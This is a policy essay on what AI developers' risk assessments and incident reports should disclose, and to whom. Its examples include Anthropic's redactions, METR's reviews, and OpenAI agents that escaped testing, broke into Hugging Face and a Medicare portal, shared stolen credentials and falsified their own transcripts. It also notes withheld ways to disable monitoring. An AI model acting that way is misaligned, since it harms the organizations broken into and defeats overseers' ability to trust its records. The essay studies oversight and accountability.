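Under SB 53, a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say whether outsiders took part in them. Smaller frontier developers publish a simpler report. Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

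The law sets no particular standards for what these documents contain, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the state Assembly. A company could therefore publish a thin assessment in full and reveal less than a competitor that redacts a thorough one.

The public gets even less information about models that a company uses only internally. Late amendments removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements, and developers now send confidential summaries to Cal OES, normally every three months. The same analysis shows that lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, in which auditors might have checked internal use on the public's behalf.

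Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to be more capable than their public ones in most cases, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed a system it called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and hadn't put it through the full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). California's law didn't require the company to tell the public that Model 2 existed.

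The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected even to the confidential summaries. They reasonably worried that criminals or foreign governments could steal them from Cal OES. They also cited the governor's expert working group as warning against this much disclosure. But the passage they quoted supports a summary at least as well as it supports their objection, because it says companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security and need to take care only with specific weaknesses.

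Europe gives officials more information than California does but promises the public less. The AI Office gets the full report on each model. The code calls for a public summary only in some cases, and that summary can leave out anything that would weaken the developer's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by California's.

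Outside auditors may soon read more of these risk assessments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire auditors by December 31. How much the public learns will depend on whether the auditors may publish their findings and what happens when a company objects. Anthropic and METR have already had to settle those questions between themselves.

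### What Anthropic withheld

In early 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The public version of the assessment had five redactions. Anthropic said it had removed text that would make misuse easier, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Its technical employees and some outside reviewers could read the full version, and it asked the reviewers to comment on the redactions.

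METR, one of those reviewers, looked at how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labeled four redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and that the fifth also protected the company's own security. In all five cases, METR thought that publishing the text would have done Anthropic some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

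This is good evidence that the redactions weren't hiding alarming news, at least at a company that knew an outsider would check them. But a report can also leave information out without marking the gap. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and several of the answers changed its opinion. For example, Anthropic said that there had been problems with a test of how well the model could carry out a suspicious task without attracting attention, and that the model's true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that skill and slightly more worried that other experiments had problems nobody had caught. People who read only Anthropic's report saw no redaction where this information was missing, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included such information.

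Anthropic's August report had a larger omission, an entire incident. The company had asked its model Mythos 5 to review a draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. Mythos 5 objected to the redaction because it considered the incident among the most informative about how well the company's models are aligned. It wrote that Anthropic could have published an abstract version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and published them, but still left the incident out.

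Mythos 5 acknowledged that a model is hardly independent when it reviews its own developer's assessment of its risks. But it had read the missing passage, and outsiders learned from its complaint that the omission was important.

Anthropic also withheld the details of some simple ways to disable its internal monitoring. Publishing them could help an attacker, or a future Claude model that came across them in its training data. Chemical companies and banks don't face the second risk, because the hazards they report on can't use the information.

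### What outside readers caught

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also objected that the survey was small and that people tend to answer such questions unreliably. From the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

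In August, Anthropic and METR disagreed about one of the warning thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. Anthropic reported that its models were below this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had read a private version of the report and a lot of other non-public data, so a member of the public could hardly have made the same check.

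The answer also affects how much outside scrutiny Anthropic has to accept. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the policy's February version requires an independent review only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". The July version uses the research threshold to define a highly capable model, so a company that decides for itself whether it has crossed that threshold also decides whether it needs a reviewer. Anthropic says that since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the company's board, has also been able to request a review. The trust hadn't requested one when the August report came out, although METR later reviewed two sections of the report.

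Readers without special access can still find weak reasoning in a risk assessment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned models as low, though Anthropic itself thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". One of those arguments put the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", so the total could hardly be lower than that. He also questioned Anthropic's confidence that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, since the company hadn't noticed its models breaking into real organizations until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. He praised the report's candor but had expected better arguments, so reading it left him slightly less confident that the risk was low. He couldn't evaluate some of the claims from outside.

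Neither kind of reader can easily find a risk that the company has overlooked. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons were off on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The February report didn't cover these platforms. In August, Anthropic disclosed the gap and raised its February risk rating from very low to low. It had reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it thought the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

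The company must also agree to the terms of a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but did neither. For the November review of the research section, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR gave readers a similar assurance in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Allowing reviewers to comment on redactions lets a company protect confidential information while making it harder to use confidentiality to hide bad news.

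But the November review described Anthropic's models as they stood on July 15, almost four months earlier. A careful review this late can correct the record, but if a model is already in use, it can't do much to prevent harm in the meantime.

### Worst cases in a reading room

In 1999 about 15,000 American plants that handled dangerous chemicals had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their plans for preventing accidents. Each plan included a worst case, such as the largest tank emptying, with estimates of how far a toxic cloud could spread and how many people lived within that distance. The EPA meant to put the plans online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable database of worst cases would help terrorists choose targets.

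Congress responded in August 1999 by exempting the worst-case analyses from public-records requests for a year and asking for two studies. The Justice Department concluded that posting the analyses online would make an attack more likely, while the EPA concluded that disclosure would give plants a reason to become safer. The compromise, adopted in 2000, put paper copies in at least 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors who show identification can read the analyses for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus those for plants near their home or workplace. They may take notes but not make copies.

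It is therefore easy to look up a nearby plant but very slow to work out which plants in the country could kill the most people, because at ten a month, one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000. The limit also hinders researchers who want to compare plants. There is little evidence on whether the reading rooms made any plant safer.

The reading-room rules were still in force in 2025. The EPA put the less sensitive parts of the plans on a searchable public website in 2024 and took it down in April 2025. By then, the Data Liberation Project, a group that publishes government data, had released a copy it got through a records request.

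A reading room would protect AI assessments less well than it protects chemical documents. The chemical rules work by making it slow to combine thousands of documents, each fairly harmless by itself. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and one paragraph about how to disable a monitor could be dangerous. An attacker could read it in a single visit and write it down. For AI, a reading room would be safe only if someone had already removed such paragraphs, and then there would be less reason to withhold the rest.

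### Secret bank ratings and published stress tests

US bank regulators keep some assessments secret and publish others. Examiners rate every bank from 1 to 5 on factors such as capital and management quality, and the bank may not reveal its rating. Regulators argue that secrecy keeps banks frank with examiners and prevents a poor rating from starting a run. The Federal Reserve also runs stress tests, which estimate how the largest banks would cope with a severe recession, and publishes the results for each bank.

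Confidential bank exam ratings contain information that investors would use. Robert DeYoung and colleagues showed in *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (2001) that examiners knew things about banks' safety that bond prices reflected only later. Secrecy also makes it harder to notice when examiners are too lenient. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting, and found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state examiners. Outsiders couldn't have discovered this without the confidential ratings.

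After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve published its records of examining the bank. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. If depositors had known, they might have pressed the bank to fix its problems, or they might have started the run sooner. Earlier research on published enforcement orders suggests that a sooner run was a serious possibility.

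Bank stress tests show that regulators can publish detailed results about named companies without obvious harm. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner found in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017) that share prices and trading volumes moved more than usual when the results came out, so the results gave investors new information. They found no sign that publication led investors and analysts to do less research of their own. However, Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra warned in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (2014) that publication could lead banks to make choices that look good in the test but are worse for the business.

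AI developers could do the same by training models to pass a known safety test. This is a reason to keep some of the questions secret, but not to hide the score. The Federal Reserve long took a similar approach, publishing results while keeping the details of its models private, although in October 2025 it proposed to publish the models too.

Officials write the bank ratings and run the Federal Reserve's tests. The banking evidence, like the evidence on OSHA's press releases, therefore supports publishing independent findings more strongly than it supports publishing everything a developer writes about itself.

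### Trade secrets, attackers and frankness

METR's review suggests that a company can protect its trade secrets by redacting a few passages instead of keeping the whole assessment secret. Five short redactions in a long report were enough to protect Anthropic's commercial and security interests, and METR could still explain its disagreements in public.

The danger from attackers is a stronger reason for secrecy when a passage describes a specific weakness the company hasn't fixed. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the overall risk rating, the list of tests or the fact that a safeguard failed. Because Anthropic had already turned its biological filters on, it could tell the public that they had been off for eleven months.

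It is harder to tell whether publication makes assessments less frank. Anthropic disclosed the filter failure in a document it knew journalists would read, and the headline was predictably unfavorable. It said it wanted other developers to check for the same problem, but The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have had no such failures, or Anthropic's headline may have persuaded them to keep quiet. Mythos 5 also judged one section of the August report "more reassuring than the full record supports", as we would expect if staff were writing with the public in mind.

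A company might be franker in a separate confidential assessment, but someone would then have to compare the two documents to find out what it had softened for the public. A reviewer can check the public version much more easily if it is the full assessment with the omissions marked.

Publication also lets outsiders see when a company changes its rules. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The new version covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic concluded that its models might give such people significant help but didn't meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, and critics couldn't have prevented it, but they could compare the two versions and ask Anthropic to explain.

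Some of the best-informed readers of a published assessment work for the company. A contractor on the rating platforms who had seen Claude answer dangerous biology questions could have noticed that the February report was missing something. She would probably never see a confidential summary sent to Cal OES, so she couldn't tell anyone if it was wrong.

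## What organizations harmed by an incident should be told

An organization that a developer's agent has broken into has the strongest claim of any outsider to see the incident report. Most outside readers want to judge the developer, but this organization also has to protect itself. It needs to know which passwords to replace, which of its users to warn, and whom to ask to pay for the cleanup.

Hugging Face had to begin its response without OpenAI's help. Its first notice, on July 16, advised users in general to replace their access tokens, because the company was still working out whose data the intruder had reached. It knew the intruder was an AI agent, but not whether someone had tricked a commercial model or was running an open one without safeguards. OpenAI had some of the information Hugging Face needed in its records. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent had found 14 Hugging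 Face user credentials in a public dataset on July 10 and posted them for other agents to use. With that list, Hugging Face could have warned the owners individually.

Few victims would cope as well as Hugging Face, which reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from recovered logs for its later technical timeline. A small charity couldn't do that, and might blame a human criminal or notice nothing. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. Until those exist, most victims will depend on the developer to tell them what happened.

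### Whether the law requires a notice

The AI incident laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU require developers to report to governments, but not to the organizations their models harmed. The White House came closest to requiring developers to tell victims in October, when it demanded, without stating penalties, that they remedy any harm. A developer can hardly remedy harm to an organization that doesn't know about it.

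Personal data breach laws require notice. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that handles data for a client must tell the client about a breach without undue delay. The client then normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. It may supply the details in phases if it doesn't have them all at once. California requires a business that holds personal data it doesn't own to notify the data's owner immediately after discovering a breach.

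These laws are poorly suited to break-ins by AI agents because they put the duty to warn on organizations that hold data. After the Hugging Face breach, they could have required Hugging Face to warn its users, but they weren't written to make OpenAI warn Hugging Face. Their drafters didn't expect the intruder to be a company that might be willing to notify its victim. The laws also apply only to personal data, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed none. An agent that copies a company's source code may do serious damage without triggering any of these duties.

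### Borrowing from software security

Security researchers already tell an affected party before the public, through a practice called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows a set time for a fix, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The private period gives the maker time to protect its users, and the deadline keeps it from putting off the repair.

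OpenAI follows this custom for software. When it discovered in July that its agents had taken over an internal server, it told JFrog, the maker of the flawed software, the next day. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in. The comparison is a little harsh, because OpenAI found the Medicare case while reviewing a huge number of old runs. But that break-in also exposed a software flaw, which OpenAI could have reported the way it reported JFrog's.

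The custom fits one part of the Medicare case well. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explained in its email that its model, without an account or password, had got the server to run instructions sent through a public reporting interface. Anyone else could have tried the same thing, so it made sense to tell the agency before the public.

Other parts of the rules for disclosing software flaws need changing. Their deadline puts pressure on a maker who may be slow to fix the flaw. After a break-in, the developer may be slow to tell the victim, so the first private message needs a deadline too. Ninety days is far too long if an agent has already taken working passwords. The seven-day rule for flaws under attack is a better guide to when to tell the public, provided the victim has had time to fix the vulnerability.

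A developer that reports harm by its own agent is admitting a failure, so it may be tempted to offer the victim details in return for silence. The notice should therefore come without conditions, and the victim should be free to publish it or to stay out of the news. Fortune reported that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI didn't name the four other services whose accounts its agents had entered, but said it would notify their owners directly. One company, Modal Labs, then confirmed its own involvement.

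It can be unclear who the victim is. Agents used one person's account on an unnamed storage service to hold stolen credentials, and OpenAI found no sign that the agents had affected the service beyond that account. In a case like this, the developer should probably tell the service, which can reach the account holder, and ask it to pass the warning on.

### A notice in three stages

Notifying victims in stages lets them learn of a break-in quickly and its cause later, since a developer rarely understands a break-in on the day it finds one. If the law requires a complete account from the start, the victim will wait weeks for it. The victim may never learn the cause if the law requires only a quick notice.

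In the first stage, the developer would tell the organization only that an agent got in, when it got in, which systems and accounts it touched, which credentials it holds, and whom to call. Three days from discovery seems a reasonable limit, since New York and Illinois allow three days for reports to the state and Anthropic took about that long to start notifying its victims. If the agent is still active, or if the passwords it stole still work, the developer should call the same day.

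The second stage, within two weeks, would add the logs of what the agent did to that organization's systems, what it copied, and where the copies are now. The third, within sixty days in most cases, would explain why the agent did it, why the safeguards failed, and what the developer has changed.

The table applies these limits to the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had recorded by August 12.

| Stage | Latest date | What Services Australia would have known | What happened |
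|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | August 15 | That a model had entered its statistics portal in June, by what route, and whom to call | OpenAI emailed this on September 10, and staff read it on September 11 |
| Logs | August 26 | Every command the agent ran and every file it read or wrote | The agency first asked OpenAI for details on September 22 |
| Cause and repair | October 11 | Why the agent broke in and what OpenAI had changed | OpenAI published an account on September 28 |

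OpenAI missed the first deadline by 26 days but met the third with almost two weeks to spare. It said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which Bot Mutiny summarizes, that it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. In effect, it held back the information the agency needed most urgently until it had details that could have waited.

The email's contents were fairly good for a first notice. It named the affected statistics page and a report, and it described how the model got in. If it had been sent in mid-August to someone who would read it, the agency could have closed the hole about four weeks earlier.

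When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in, he said the model had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI's published account didn't confirm this, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), and investigators were still looking into it. OpenAI and Australia could have compared OpenAI's record of the model's commands with the server's logs to help check this claim. The comparison matters because OpenAI's agents have sometimes falsified their own transcripts.

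A staged duty to notify wouldn't have fixed the delay on the Australian side, where the agency took 11 days to contact OpenAI after reading the email, even though the email offered a briefing. It also wouldn't have shortened the weeks before OpenAI found the break-in. Hoefer suggests separately tracking when an incident happens, when the developer detects it and when the developer gives notice. A staged duty controls only when the developer gives notice.

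The duty to notify an organization within three days should begin only when the developer has good evidence that an agent got in, used credentials nobody had given it, or changed something. Without that condition, developers could reasonably object that the limit will produce false alarms. A review of billions of runs will turn up many cases in which an agent only checked whether it could get in, and an organization that receives several harmless notices may ignore the next one. Some notices sent on good evidence will still be wrong, but checking a server unnecessarily does much less harm than leaving it open for a month.

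### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach

Companies fear, with good reason, that whatever they tell a victim will appear in a lawsuit. In November 2025 hackers took names, email addresses and other details of OpenAI users from Mixpanel, an analytics company. A user filed a class action against both companies on December 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025).

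The Hugging Face breach has led to at least two suits. On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California law. Much of the suit's account of the attack comes from OpenAI's technical report and the METR investigation OpenAI invited, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

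The California Attorney General's Office sued in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A lawyer at a rival developer could read these two complaints and conclude that a company's candor will be used against it in court.

But the state also accuses OpenAI of saying too little. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Some of those messages may have been notices to victims, in which case the victims got only what the state calls "high-level descriptions". OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and dealt constructively with the attorney general,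 according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Both accounts could be accurate, because the detailed reports cover one incident and the state wants to know about all of them.

The fight over documents has so far been about those subpoenas. In the lawsuits, the plaintiffs mainly want other things. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from entering computers without permission, directly or through its agents, and it doesn't ask for damages. California wants the court to change how OpenAI operates and make the company give up profits from the practices the state calls dangerous. Either plaintiff could demand internal records once its case is under way.

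Victims answer the companies' fear by pointing out that a sealed report leaves victims without proof. If the attorney general of California can't easily get the full record, a small company whose server was damaged by an AI agent has little chance. It could sue and then demand the documents, but it would first need to know whom to sue and be able to give a plausible account of what happened.

Hugging Face itself hasn't sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for this but didn't list them. One may be that a platform used by AI developers wants to stay on good terms with them. LASST therefore had to claim that it was injured itself, because its staff had spent dozens of hours on briefings about the breach. A court may well find that injury insufficient, and could then dismiss the suit before OpenAI has to produce anything.

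Since January, California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But LASST's claim under the state's computer crime law alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly, and Fischer and Presta note that the federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access. A plaintiff using either law will want evidence of what people at the company knew, which is what the company most wants to protect.

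### Open facts and protected analysis

American air accident investigations offer a compromise. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its investigators' factual reports and its conclusions about the probable cause. Congress has barred people suing for damages from using the Board's conclusions as evidence, but they can use the factual reports. A passenger's relatives can therefore prove in court what the aircraft did, and the Board can publish its view of the cause without deciding who pays damages.

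For an AI break-in, the facts would include the times, the systems, the agent's commands, the alerts and who received them. The protected analysis would include the engineers' later arguments about why the safeguards failed and which other weaknesses worry them. The third notice falls between the two, since the victim needs the developer's conclusion about the cause to judge whether the break-in could happen again. In the United States, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. A law could protect the third notice in the same way and leave the first two usable in court.

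GovAI also proposes piloting safe harbors for candid, early reports. A government can sensibly waive its own fines in return for candor, but waiving the victim's claim as well would be unfair, since the victim gets nothing in exchange.

The compromise is harder to apply when one document is both a record of facts and a tool for learning. Florida's hospitals faced this problem. In 2004, the state's voters adopted Amendment 7, which gives patients a constitutional right to a hospital's records of adverse medical incidents. A year later, the federal patient safety act created a privilege that conflicted with that right.

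Jean Charles sued Southern Baptist Hospital, claiming its negligence had left his sister with a brain injury, and asked for its incident records. The hospital handed over some. It withheld others, mostly the "occurrence reports" that staff file when something goes wrong, because it had sent them to a patient safety organization, according to Katten's *Florida Supreme Court Rules That Hospital Adverse Medical Incidents*. The trial court ordered the hospital to produce them, but an appeals court reversed that order.

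In January 2017 the Florida Supreme Court sided with Charles. According to Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), the court reasoned that the federal system is voluntary and that a hospital can't make records secret just by filing them there. State law already required the hospital to keep these records. In its petition to the US Supreme Court, Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) objected that the ruling let a state override Congress's definition of protected material. This was a serious argument because the federal privilege applies despite any contrary state law, but the Court declined to hear the case.

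In *Court rules patient-safety info subject to litigation discovery*, Parks recounts the American Medical Association's warning that exposure to lawsuits can stifle the sharing of incident reports. This was a prediction, not a measured fall in Florida's reporting. I expect hospitals would be more likely to write vaguer reports than fewer, because they had to keep the disputed records.

An AI law could avoid Florida's dispute by stating in advance that a fact doesn't become secret because of where a company sends it, whether to Cal OES or to a lawyer. OpenAI's report says it retained CrowdStrike and other experts "to assist counsel", which may help it keep their written findings out of court. American privilege law protects what a client tells a lawyer, but not the underlying facts. This helps a victim only if someone has recorded those facts elsewhere, so the law would also have to make developers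 preserve their logs.

The developer would write the factual record, so a victim that doubts it should be able to have an outside expert check it against the original logs, with the developer's trade secrets protected.

The hardest category is what employees knew beforehand. After an alert on June 27, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the test continue. A victim would see that advice as a fact about how the break-in happened, while the company would see it as one engineer's judgment under pressure and worry that nobody will write such advice down again if it ends up in court. The date of the document could settle most such disputes. Anything employees wrote before the company learned of the harm would count as fact, and anything they wrote afterwards to learn from it would count as analysis. Hugging Face could then get the June 27 alert and the advice, but not a later memo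 about whether the advice was reasonable. This rule would probably lead some engineers to give such advice by phone instead of in writing.

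## What researchers and the public should be able to read

An organization that an AI agent has broken into needs to know what happened to its own systems. Researchers usually want to know why it happened and whether another company's model would do the same, and they can rarely learn this from a summary. After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that OpenAI's first announcement left open: how hard it had been to escape the test environment, whether the prompt had pushed the agents toward cheating, and how far the models differed from the ones customers use. If the environment was hard to escape, every developer with a similar model has a problem, whereas an easy escape would make the breach mainly a lesson about one company's security.

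### The records behind a summary

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records an investigator would need to tell one cause from another. These records fall into four kinds.

| Material | Examples | What a researcher could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, the model's written reasoning, its actions, what its tools returned | Where the agent went wrong and what it had just read |
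| System documents | Training methods, standing instructions, records of recent changes | Whether a change to the model or its software introduced the problem |
| Tool records | Permissions, credentials, error messages | Whether the agent had more access than its task required |
| The model | The same version with the same settings | Whether the failure happens again, and what prevents it |

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, illustrates the gap. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot give away private data without the user doing anything. The public notices explain this, but they don't show whether Copilot mistook the attacker's instructions for its user's or recognized them as untrusted and followed them anyway. Labeling outside text more clearly might fix the first problem, but it would do little if Copilot had already recognized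 the text as untrusted. Without the logs, outsiders also can't judge whether Microsoft's repair dealt with the cause.

Researchers sometimes need the model too, because a log records only one run. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs. At that rate, a researcher who reran the tests would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing another. If she also had the log, she could restart the model from just before the break-in and repeat that step a few hundred times. She could then change one line of the prompt and see whether the model still broke in.

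Logs can also be misleading. Ezell and colleagues point out that the reasoning a model writes down isn't always what drives its actions, and OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. Researchers should therefore also get records that the agent could not alter, such as network traffic.

Ezell and colleagues would limit the incident report to a redacted log, the exact version of the model and basic facts about its tools. The developer would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request. After a severe incident, the developer might also let investigators work with the model on site or through a special connection. Investigators can get the complete logs only if they still exist. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers an arrangement under which they normally stored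 nothing.

### Different readers, different details

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes "differential disclosure", in which different types of reader receive different information. Only governments would learn how a developer builds and trains its models. Governments, participating developers and outside experts would receive risk assessments, accounts of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. An incident report would describe the dangerous behavior but omit the model's design, training methods, computing power and data. The copies for developers and experts could also omit the company's name.

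Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, and a developer might accept the scheme. But it can hide the cause of an incident from the experts meant to explain it. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. OpenAI thought that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Under differential disclosure, an outside expert could read about the flattery but might not learn about the training changes.

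Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that information about training and information about safety overlap, and they don't precisely separate the two. One way to address this would be to let an expert ask the government for a particular training detail when other evidence suggests it is relevant. The government could then release that detail without releasing the whole file.

### Europe's experiment with vetted researchers

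Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already gives outside researchers a legal right to see companies' internal data. The EU wrote the law for online platforms, and the article covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU.

To get data that is already public, researchers apply to the company itself. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and companies that decide which fields and records to include. The European Commission found that X had used restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews and tight quotas, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The Commission fined X in a decision that also covered other breaches.

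A regulator instead decides who can access internal data. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most of the large platforms because their European headquarters are there. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains how it assesses applications, and the law firm Matheson outlines what happens afterwards.

1. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator in her own country, which gives an opinion, or directly to the regulator in the platform's country, which makes the decision.
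2. The regulator checks seven conditions. The researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, be able to protect the data, ask only for what the project needs, study systemic risks in the EU, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. If she passes, the regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger its security or trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative. The two sides may try mediation, but the regulator decides whether to change the request.
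5. The researcher gets access on set terms, and can lose it at any time.

This lets the company defend its secrets without choosing its own critics. So far, however, the process has produced no data. The portal opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported that no researcher had obtained access by then. On September 16, Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS told a conference that regulators still hadn't approved any applications, according to notes on her talk in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

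In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain why their team's request for data was rejected. They wanted TikTok data, some of it internal, to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, and the team applied on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the application 114 days later because the team had failed five of the seven conditions. They hadn't proved that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were in a language the regulator couldn't accept. They mostly blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application and for applying before the regulators had published guidance.

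The lack of approvals is weak evidence against vetting, since the process is new, some applications were poor and the Irish regulator has limited staff. The delay would still be a serious problem for AI incidents. If a developer deleted its logs after 30 days, the logs would have been gone for twelve weeks by the time the regulator answered an application like Goanta and Iamnitchi's. An AI regulator could avoid this by vetting researchers in advance, so after an incident it would only have to decide which data they could see. As soon as the incident report arrived, it could also order the developer to preserve the logs.

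Article 40 also requires researchers to specify the data they need, but *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that people who have never seen a company's internal data may be unable to do so. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. An AI researcher would have a worse problem, because she can't request the log of an incident she has never heard of. The regulator would have to give vetted researchers an index of the reports it holds and the records behind each one.

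Two other rules in Article 40 would need care. Researchers comparing several platforms must apply separately for each, so comparing five AI developers would take five applications. And a strict test of commercial independence could exclude some of the few people with the right skills. METR, for instance, accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its investigation. Disclosing such support seems better than banning it, at least while most universities can't afford to run a frontier model over a huge set of logs.

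Article 40 is about to apply to an AI developer. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional obligations (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Researchers could then ask for internal data, such as how often ChatGPT's safeguards fail for European users. They would probably have trouble getting the logs of the Hugging Face breach, because the agents involved were running in an internal test and not as part of ChatGPT.

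### Checking a draft without censoring it

Someone should read a researcher's draft before publication, because a single sentence could reveal a working password or how to switch off a monitor. But a reviewer who can remove dangerous details may be tempted to remove criticism too.

The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyze its confidential records in a secure environment. Staff check the results before release to make sure nobody could identify a person or business from them, but they don't block results because the Bureau dislikes the conclusions. A similar arrangement for AI incidents could cover more dangerous material than the chemical plants' reading rooms, which are open to the public.

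Review by the company is riskier, even if the company behaves well. For a study of the 2020 US election, Meta gave a team of academics unusual access to Facebook and Instagram data. The academics had the final say over the papers, and Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, thought the research was trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew much more than the academics about what data existed.

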